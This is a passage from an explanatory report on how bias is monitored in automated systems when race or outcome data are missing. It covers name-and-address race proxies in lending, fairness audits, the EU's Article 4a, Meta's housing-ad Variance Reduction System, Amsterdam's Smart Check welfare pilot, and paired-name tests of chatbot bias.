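These probabilities are correct only if the census figures fit the people who apply, and if surname and address are independent within each group. In an example from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), the second condition fails because Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. Accuracy also varies by group. On Florida voter records, BISG was right about 85% of the time but missed 99% of people in the category "Other", according to figures cited in *STRATA* (2025).

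### How the estimate distorts a measured gap

A monitor can use the probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns each person to a single group, usually the most likely one. Weighting splits each person between groups, so the applicant above would count as 0.625 of a Black applicant and 0.35 of a white one. Either method can misestimate the gap between groups even when every probability is correct.

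Suppose 100 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods. Applicants from the first are 80% Black and 20% white, those from the second are the reverse, and surnames add no information about race. Bank A approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants in both places. Bank B ignores race and approves 44% of everyone in the first neighbourhood and 56% in the second. Both banks approve 44 people in the first and 56 in the second, so a monitor without race data cannot tell them apart.

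| Gap in approval rates | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 7.2 points |
| Estimate by weighting | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Estimate by thresholding | 12 points | 12 points |

With a tolerance of 10 points, weighting would miss Bank A and thresholding would wrongly flag Bank B. The approvals are consistent with any gap from 52 points in favour of white applicants to 28 points in favour of Black applicants. Xin and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Kallus and colleagues that proxies alone usually determine only a range of possible gaps.

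Weighting understates a gap when one group fares worse even among people with the same surname and address, as at Bank A. McCartan and colleagues show that collecting more data does not remove this error, so a sequential test's interval would narrow around the wrong figure.

Studies that had a better measure of race to compare against have found errors in both directions.

| Gap | Better measure of race | Estimate from names and addresses |
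|---|---|---|
| Democratic registration, Black and white voters | 54.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Small-business loan approval, Black and other applicants | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Monthly car insurance premium, Black and white voters | 2.66 | 3.42 |
| Monthly car insurance premium, Hispanic and white voters | 3.55 | 3.32 |

The first row comes from McCartan and colleagues, who used North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. The loan figures come from *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023), which studied about 12,000 applicants to an online loan marketplace. Its benchmark was itself an estimate, made by running software on applicants' LinkedIn photographs and checking the output by hand. On a separate set of loans with self-reported race, the photo-based estimates identified Black borrowers much better than BISG did, with a correlation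 of 0.87 against 0.52.

For the insurance figures, Xin and colleagues linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average premium for their postal area, age and sex. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters were labelled white. Mixing the groups this way would by itself have reduced the Black–white premium gap from 2.66 to 1.71, but the measured gap grew because the errors varied with each area's racial make-up and wealth, which were also related to premiums. Race could affect these premiums only through area, age and sex, so the case resembles Bank B.

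A proxy can predict group membership accurately and still misestimate the disparity between groups. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) found that BISG predicted reported race better than the other proxies tested on mortgage data. Xin and colleagues note that the study also found that BISG tended to overstate disparities.

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction that compares surnames within an area. Suppose 90% of local people with one surname are Black, compared with 10% of those with another, and the bank approves 42% of applicants with the first surname and 58% of those with the second. The share of Black people differs by 80 points and the approval rate by 16, which implies a racial gap in approvals of 20 points (16 ÷ 0.8). On the voter records, their method estimated a gap of 48.5 points, removing about 80% of the error. The method assumes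 that surnames have no effect of their own on the outcome, so it could fail if a lender discriminated by name.

Using BISG to judge lenders may also change whom they approve. In Greenwald and colleagues' model, a lender can improve its measured record by approving more white applicants whose names and addresses lead BISG to classify them as Black. The loan data fit this prediction but do not prove that lenders did this deliberately.

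Even a good estimate may not reach the people who could act on it. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that only a separate compliance team could see group data, because lenders feared that developers might build race into a model. One engineer described developers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found a disparity. Another lender lets developers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because enough runs could indirectly reveal demographic information.

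The interviewees named regulators' examinations as the main reason for this work. The CFPB has since removed liability for disparate impact (unjustified differences in outcomes) from Regulation B. Lenders may now feel less pressure to test, although courts have consistently read the underlying Act as prohibiting disparate impact.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

A bank finds out about defaults late, and only among the people it approved, so its repayment data can give a misleading picture of fairness. For example, the bank in the earlier table of invented loan decisions satisfied equalized odds exactly, yet 27% of its borrowers in group 0 (12 of 44) would default, compared with 14% in group 1 (8 of 56).

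Black and colleagues heard from a lawyer whose institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with historical rates, and treats the model as low risk if it does not make the disparity worse. This shortcut gives an answer before any new loan defaults, but it uses past disparities as the baseline, and the historical rates cover only people who received loans.

A monitor can't calculate error rates directly until outcomes are known. Known outcomes are called labels in machine learning. Without them, a monitor can run immediately, but it has to infer the error rates from the inputs and the model's scores and decisions.

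A monitor without outcome data cannot determine error rates unless it makes some assumption about outcomes. Suppose two banks have identical applicants, scores and decisions, but defaults are equally common among both groups' borrowers at one bank and concentrated in one group at the other. The monitor receives the same data from both banks, so it must produce the same result for both, and at least one result will be wrong.

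Confidence-based estimation deals with missing outcomes by assuming that the model's own probabilities are accurate. Suppose a bank approves ten people with an 80% predicted chance of repaying and refuses ten with a 30% chance. The expected defaults are 2 among those approved and 7 among those refused, so the estimated false positive rate, the share of defaulters who were approved, is 2 in 9, or 22%. If a recession lowers the true chances of repaying to 60% and 10%, the expected defaults rise to 4 and 9, and the rate becomes 4 in 13, or 31%. The estimate stays at 22% as long as the applicants' data doesn't change, because the model still predicts the same probabilities.

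### Drift that feature explanations missed

Another approach is to monitor which inputs drive the model's decisions. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested this on COMPAS defendant records. They trained a model on the original data, then added artificial noise to age and race in the test data. A false positive here is a defendant the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

| Result under strong drift | Protected group | Other group |
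|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before | 37.84% | 10.17% |
| False positive rate after | 70.39% | 36.17% |
| Increase | 32.55 points | 26 points |
| Accuracy before | 63.93% | 67.98% |
| Accuracy after | 59.78% | 63.63% |

False positive rates rose sharply in both groups, while accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each. The difference between the groups' false positive rates grew from 27.7 to 34.2 points, but the ratio between them fell from 3.7 to 1.9. A monitor would therefore have shown the disparity worsening if it tracked the difference, but improving if it tracked the ratio.

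The explanations barely changed. Zafar and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which credits each input with part of a prediction, and age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the drift. In their broader COMPAS tests with the same type of model, two kinds of noise left the set of top inputs unchanged, although one kind changed their order. An auditor who took stable explanations as evidence of stable behaviour would have missed the rise in false positives.

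Two other signals did respond. A classifier trained to tell new data from old succeeded, which showed that the data had changed but not which input had changed or who was affected. A simple decision tree trained to imitate the model had age among its top five inputs before the drift but not after. The proposed framework combines several signals and calls for an audit if any of them changes.

The framework flagged the need for an audit in all 22 reported combinations of dataset, drift and model. All 22 contained drift, so the tests do not show how often the framework would raise false alarms. In one case it raised an alert although a standard performance score had fallen only from 87.00 to 86.99. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue. They calculated the false positive rates afterwards from known outcomes, which a court would not yet have for new defendants.

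Explanations may be more useful for comparing groups than for detecting drift. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that trains a second classifier to guess a person's group from the explanation of the model's decision about them. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. The test requires group labels but not outcomes.

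### What an auditor can learn from answers alone

Outside auditors can often only submit cases to a model and read its answers. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured how many cases such an audit needs. The models tested predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the auditor checked whether the results for men and women differed by more than 5 points.

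After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap of 5 points or less. The auditor stops and reports a violation when the larger gap fits 16 times better, or compliance when the smaller gap fits about 4.8 times better. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the available cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

The auditor saw yes/no answers, scores between 0 and 1, or logits, the raw numbers the model converts into scores. The table gives the average number of cases over 20 runs for the more thoroughly trained of two models. One dataset covers Californians in 2018, and the other is a standard benchmark called Adult.

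| Test and data | True gap | Yes/no answers | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Demographic parity, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Equal opportunity, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (often inconclusive) |
| Equal opportunity, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,757 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,512 (mostly inconclusive) |

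Access to logits cut the work needed for the parity audits by more than half, but access to scores made little difference on the California data. For equal opportunity, which compares only people who actually earn more than $50,000, more access sometimes made no difference or made a verdict harder to reach. The size of the gap also mattered a great deal, as the two parity rows show.

Stopping early also made the audits less likely to reach the right verdict. With yes/no answers, the California parity audit found the violation in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, whereas an audit with a fixed sample of 4,000 found it every time. On Adult, the equal opportunity audit reached the right verdict in only 20% of runs. The stopping limits lack the betting test's guarantee against false alarms, although wrong verdicts were rare in these experiments.

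Audits of scores can also miss differences in decisions, because they compare average scores. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.6, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the system would approve all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

The researchers gave their auditor everyone's sex and, for the equal opportunity tests, their true income. A real auditor might have neither. One model, which the researchers had adjusted to equalise positive predictions on Adult, had a parity gap of just 0.4 points but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points. An auditor who had group labels and the model's yes/no answers, but not true incomes, could have passed it.

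### Sensitive data under EU law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation (listed in the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*). Sex and age are not among them, so a bank can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

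The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them, to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. A bank that bought a credit-scoring model was a deployer, so it was not covered. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this on 27 July 2026. It replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that deployers' actions can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate.

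The permission is exceptional. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
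- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions fit a one-off test better than continuous monitoring. A bank that corrects a bias has to delete the data it used, so if drift brought the bias back, the bank would need new data to notice. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also stop an outside auditor from examining the sensitive data, so the bank might have to run the auditor's test itself. Article 4a does not specify how good an alternative must be to rule out using the real data. The errors in BISG could support an argument that estimates from names and addresses are not good enough.

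Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Another part of the Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the rules for many stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and access to essential services, now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Until then, much of this monitoring will depend on other laws or on organisations choosing to do it.

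In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting the extended permission to use sensitive data to strictly necessary cases with a clearly defined scope, according to the National Law Review. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, includes the new rules on special categories of data among the safeguards that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates". The regulation itself treats bias detection as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

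## Bias monitoring in use: Meta's housing ads and Amsterdam's welfare checks

In 2023 Meta and the city of Amsterdam each monitored a live system for bias without all the data they needed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not know its users' race. Amsterdam could not tell whether its model had wrongly selected a welfare applicant for investigation until the investigation was done. Meta used its measurements to adjust ad delivery automatically, while Amsterdam used them to decide whether to keep its model.

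### Why Meta began to measure who sees housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bars discrimination in housing and in ads for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act. Advertisers choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then determine who in that audience sees the ad by predicting who will find it relevant. In part of the case, the government alleged that these predictions relied partly on traits such as race and sex. An ad aimed at a whole city could therefore be shown mostly to one group without the advertiser intending it.

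Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a penalty of $115,054 and stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. Meta launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to employment and credit ads that October, although the settlement did not require this.

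### The eligible ratio, the delivery ratio and the variance

VRS applies to ads that advertisers declare as housing ads. Meta also screens ads and refuses to run housing ads that lack this declaration. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The system takes users' sex from their profiles and uses BISG to estimate their race from surname and postcode, assigning a group when its probability exceeds 50%. It adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy.

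Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. For each group, VRS computes two shares:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members in 30 days / impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in 30 days

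delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

The variance of the ad is half the sum of the differences between the two, ignoring their signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men for the two ratios to match. (In statistics, "variance" usually means something else, the average squared distance from a mean.)

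The eligible ratio counts impressions, so heavy users of the platform count for more. If an eligible audience has 100 men who each saw 20 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 30, the women's eligible ratio is 3,000 out of 5,000, or 60%. An ad that gives women 60% of its impressions then has zero variance. This weighting is somewhat reasonable because people who use the platform more have more chances to see any ad, but it ties the standard of fairness to how Meta delivered ads in the past. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for the US non-profit Upturn, argues that the goal should not depend on earlier delivery.

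A small group can also lose much of its share of an ad's delivery while the variance stays small. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's delivery to those groups is 70%, 5%, 15% and 10%. The variance is 10%, but Black users' share of delivery is only a third of their share of the eligible audience.

### How the measurement changes the bids

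Each time Meta has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction between the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. VRS applies a multiplier to the bid. For example, a housing ad with a bid of $2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01 has a total value of 0.07 (2 × 0.03 + 0.01) and loses to a rival ad at 0.08. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the housing ad's total value to 0.10, so it wins.

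A machine learning module trained on past data raises or lowers the bid. It uses the latest variance measurement and a string of numbers that summarises the user to predict which adjustment is most likely to reduce the variance. It does not receive the user's race or sex. Advertisers do not see the multiplier or its effect on their costs.

VRS takes its first measurement only after enough people have seen the ad, then repeats the cycle for as long as the ad runs. In Imana and colleagues' tests, it began to take effect after a few hours. VRS can change who sees the ad next but cannot undo the displays that produced an imbalance.

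### Targets and results

The settlement sets targets for VRS coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit of 10% or 5%. These targets rose in stages during 2023. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions alongside results from three four-month periods. The first results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews the system. The others come from Guidehouse reports of the same title issued in March and October 2024.

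| Ads within the limit | Target, May–Aug 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2023 | Final target | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 87.2% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 79.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

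Meta met every target in all three periods. It also met a separate set of slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions, though it met one of these, for estimated race, by only 1.2 percentage points in late 2023. The results for race improved between late 2023 and mid-2024, while the targets stayed the same.

The Justice Department accepted VRS because it concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the deal as the first to put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, presents VRS as one of several protections and the product of more than a year's work with the department. Meta had already stopped housing, employment and credit advertisers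 in the US from targeting people by age, gender or postcode.

Coverage counts every ad within the limit, including ads that would have met it without VRS, so 95% coverage does not show how many ads the system corrected.

### What the reviewer receives and cannot check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the fees. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse a table with a row for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. Each row contains a coded identifier, the impressions by group for the eligible audience and for the ad, and Meta's figure for the variance. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage and compares them with Meta's figures. The coverage figures matched in all three periods.

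This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse can do little to check the counts that go into it. Guidehouse had no access to records of individual displays, does not run test ads, and receives no information about cost. The settlement entitles it to request further information it considers necessary, and the court can settle disputes, but the information must serve to verify the agreed targets, which do not include costs or the number of people reached.

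Guidehouse tested the method on artificial data that it created. Meta estimates each ad's eligible ratio from a sample of users instead of the whole audience, which can change the results. In the artificial data for the October 2023 report, 39.2% of ads were within the 5% limit for race when Guidehouse used the full audience, but 43.6% were when it used Meta's samples. An overestimate of 4.4 points on real ads would have exceeded Meta's margins for race in the following period. However, the artificial ads may not resemble real ones, and Meta has since used larger samples. Guidehouse accepted the sampling because the parties had agreed to it in advance and because it judged the samples large enough.

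While following up the results of these tests, Meta found that software in the live system was returning samples that were too small. Almost every sample should have contained at least 75% of the users requested, but in late 2023 only 89.8% of samples did. Guidehouse estimated that the largest effect this could have had on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

### Running the same ad with and without VRS

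Imana and colleagues evaluated VRS without Meta's help, by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as housing, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the declaration, so the researchers used six other ads, one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services, and two for universities. They tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Every ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received at least 1,100 impressions.

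The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Meta reports the region where people saw an ad but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from the region.

Guidehouse's reports suggest that VRS reduced the racial variance, which was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without VRS, but below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. There was less gender variance to correct, since it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without VRS.

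The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of their own VRS ads. This method is partly circular, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. But the estimate was 42% Black and 58% white users, almost the same as the 43% and 57% among voters whom Meta had matched to accounts. This makes the finding more credible.

However, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other, so other advertisers' bids could explain some of the difference within a pair. Repeating the tests on three audiences reduces that risk. Real housing ads, or campaigns with far larger budgets, might not lose the same share of their audience.

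VRS performed worse outside housing. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a credit or employment ad, Black users received 55–60% of its impressions, compared with 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad and 60–65% without VRS. The variance for the credit and employment versions stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, shown to three audiences. Meta has no legal targets to meet for credit or employment ads.

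### How an ad can meet the target without helping anyone

Suppose an ad has 650 impressions among men and 350 among women, and each group's eligible ratio is 50%. The variance is 15%. Meta could bring it to zero by moving 150 impressions from men to women. It could also cut men's impressions to 350 and leave women's unchanged, in which case no woman would gain anything. Critics call this second method levelling down, and the settlement does not rule it out.

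Imana and colleagues found that VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared in four of the six pairs that used the hair product ad. In a fifth pair, the ad lost a substantial part of its audience in one group without a comparable gain in the other. The researchers conclude that VRS makes impressions scarcer and therefore more expensive.

The variance also doesn't reflect how many different people see an ad. Showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman produces equal impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible ratios for men and women are equal. Coverage gives a small ad the same weight as a huge one. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions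 uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for small and large ads, and a check by the reviewer.

To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, the researchers tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For each group, this reached more people than VRS in the great majority of 36 comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers cannot do this themselves because Meta does not let them target by such traits, but the researchers argue that Meta could do it for them. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and Meta would still have to estimate race. Still, the result suggests that the higher cost comes from the design of VRS rather than the goal of balanced delivery.

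### Oversight after 2024

The settlement ran for four years, until 27 June 2026. The US Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The latest is from October 2024 and was revised that December. As of November 2025, the court docket contained no filing after January 2023, so neither side had asked the court to end the settlement early.

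VRS was still in use in June 2025, according to Ebadolahi. It is unclear whether Guidehouse's reviews continued through 2025 and 2026, or whether Meta has kept the system running since its obligation was due to end.

### Amsterdam's model and its first bias test

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model intended to eventually take over the first screening. The city hoped the model would select fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

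The stakes were high because an earlier Dutch algorithm had contributed to a national scandal. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, follows the project from design to cancellation. Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets, benefits history and the number of addresses on file. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to understand than those of most models. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and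 tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Smart Check selected people for investigation, and the city monitored it for bias by separately analyzing whom it selected. Under the city's standard, people from different groups should be wrongly investigated at similar rates, which resembles the part of equalized odds that requires equal false positive rates.

The first model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly select applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly select men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender, so the differences must have come from other characteristics. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly select Dutch nationals and women.

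### Reweighting and the live pilot

The team then gave past applications with meaningful errors less weight in training if they came from non-Western applicants and more if they came from Western applicants, so that the model would learn a weaker link between errors and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants. In the next tests, the model was equally likely to wrongly select Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and according to internal figures it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

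Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that balancing one trait would not protect people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already called for an end to the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in spring 2023. Smart Check scored applications while a caseworker reviewed the same ones, so the city could compare the results. After nearly 1,600 applications, the model was selecting more people than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding those who warranted investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

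| Who made the selection | People more likely to be wrongly selected |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, tested in May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, tested before launch | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals, women |

The investigation does not establish why the bias reversed. The people in the pilot may have differed from those in the training data. Past welfare investigations cover only people someone had already decided to investigate, so weights that balance the errors among them may overcorrect among ordinary applicants.

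The pilot was small, so chance could also have played a part. If a fair model wrongly selected 80 people in a pilot with equal numbers of women and men, the split would be at least as uneven as 46 women and 34 men about one time in five. The city said it could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying it had proved discrimination.

### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

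In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias in the human process but postponed it several times.

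De Zwart doubts that a city may legitimately judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, so better results would not have resolved his objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact the people the city was trying to reach. She also worried that the many technical protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

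Berkers's point weakens the argument that bias alone was reason to stop the pilot, since the caseworkers' errors ran in the same direction. Performance was a stronger reason. The city had built Smart Check to select fewer people, and to do so more accurately, but in the pilot it did neither. A longer trial would have produced better evidence about the bias, but it would also have put more applicants through a system with no demonstrated benefit.

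### Why only Meta could automate the correction

VRS can correct an ad within hours because each display immediately updates the delivery ratio, with no need to wait for outcomes. Amsterdam's measure depended on knowing which selections were wrong, which the city could learn only after an investigation. A mistaken correction would also have been more serious in Amsterdam, where it could have led to a home visit or a late payment.

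Automation also limited what Meta's monitor could achieve. VRS adjusts bids to reduce one number, and neither that number nor the coverage target shows whether fewer people are reached or costs rise. Amsterdam had set two criteria, fairness and accuracy, and could compare its system with caseworkers' decisions, so it could conclude that the whole system was not worth keeping. Imana and colleagues similarly recommend a second condition for VRS, that an ad should not receive fewer impressions than it would without the correction.

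Outsiders found problems in both systems that the official checks had not covered, but they had much more access to Amsterdam's system than to Meta's. In response to a public records request, Amsterdam released several versions of its model and data on how it had scored real applicants. Lighthouse Reports used these to find that Smart Check was also more likely to wrongly select people with children, which the city had not tested for. To study Meta's system, Imana and colleagues had to buy ads, infer race from location and estimate the baseline Meta was using.

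## Detecting bias in what chatbots write

Meta could count who saw an ad, and Amsterdam could count whom its model selected. But a chatbot produces text, and one answer rarely shows whether the user's identity affected it. Suppose a user named Ashley asks for five "ECE" projects and the chatbot suggests classroom activities. "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The answer is evidence of bias only if the chatbot would have suggested circuits to a user named Anthony, which Ashley's conversation cannot show.

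Even Anthony's answer would not be enough to show bias, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, uses a request like this as an example. If the chatbot gave everyone either kind of project half the time, a quarter of all pairs of answers would match the stereotype by chance, and another quarter would reverse it. ChatGPT's mix of answers varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

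### How a paired comparison works

The tester starts from a real or realistic request. Eloundou and colleagues used only the first message of each stored chat, because a different first answer could have changed what the user wrote next. The tester then picks names associated with each group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), for example, takes most of its names from North Carolina voter records and requires each name to have a 90% association with one combination of gender and ethnicity. The tester puts each name where the chatbot would normally find it, such as ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one chat to the next. The chatbot answers the request once for each name.

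A second model, the grader, reads the request and both answers. In OpenAI's version, it picks one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, the reverse would, or neither would. The researchers don't tell the grader who received which answer. When they did, it labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the genders. It grades each pair in both orders because the order can affect its choice.

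The score subtracts the effect of chance:

net rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that reverse it

If 30 of 10,000 pairs match the stereotype and 22 reverse it, the net rate is 0.08%. If names have no effect, the two shares should be about equal and the net rate close to zero.

Rare effects take many pairs to detect. If 0.11% of pairs match a stereotype and 0.01% reverse it, a single test at the 5% level needs about 9,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares are 2.2% and 0.2%, about 460 pairs are enough. It therefore helps to separately test the kinds of request where stereotypes are most common.

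A newer variant, in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), removes signs of the user's identity from a conversation but keeps every fact relevant to the task. The grader then scores how much the original answer differs in substance from a fresh answer to the edited conversation. The grader is told not to guess whether identity caused the difference; the tester works that out from many comparisons.

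A grader that checks only substance will miss differences in tone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) examined career advice that chatbots gave to users from eight identity groups. The chatbots never refused, and each model's average answer length was similar across groups. Their tone still varied between groups, a difference that counting refusals would not have detected.

### OpenAI's study of names

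Eloundou and colleagues drew on 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They tested six OpenAI models and used GPT-4o as the grader.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Stereotypes were most common in stories, because open-ended tasks give a model the most freedom. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers to different groups. They also tested four models before the reinforcement learning that steers a model towards preferred answers, and found roughly 3 to 12 times as much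 gender bias.

These rates depend on the grader, so the researchers asked paid volunteers to judge some pairs from public chats. The table shows how closely three graders' ratings followed the average human rating, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
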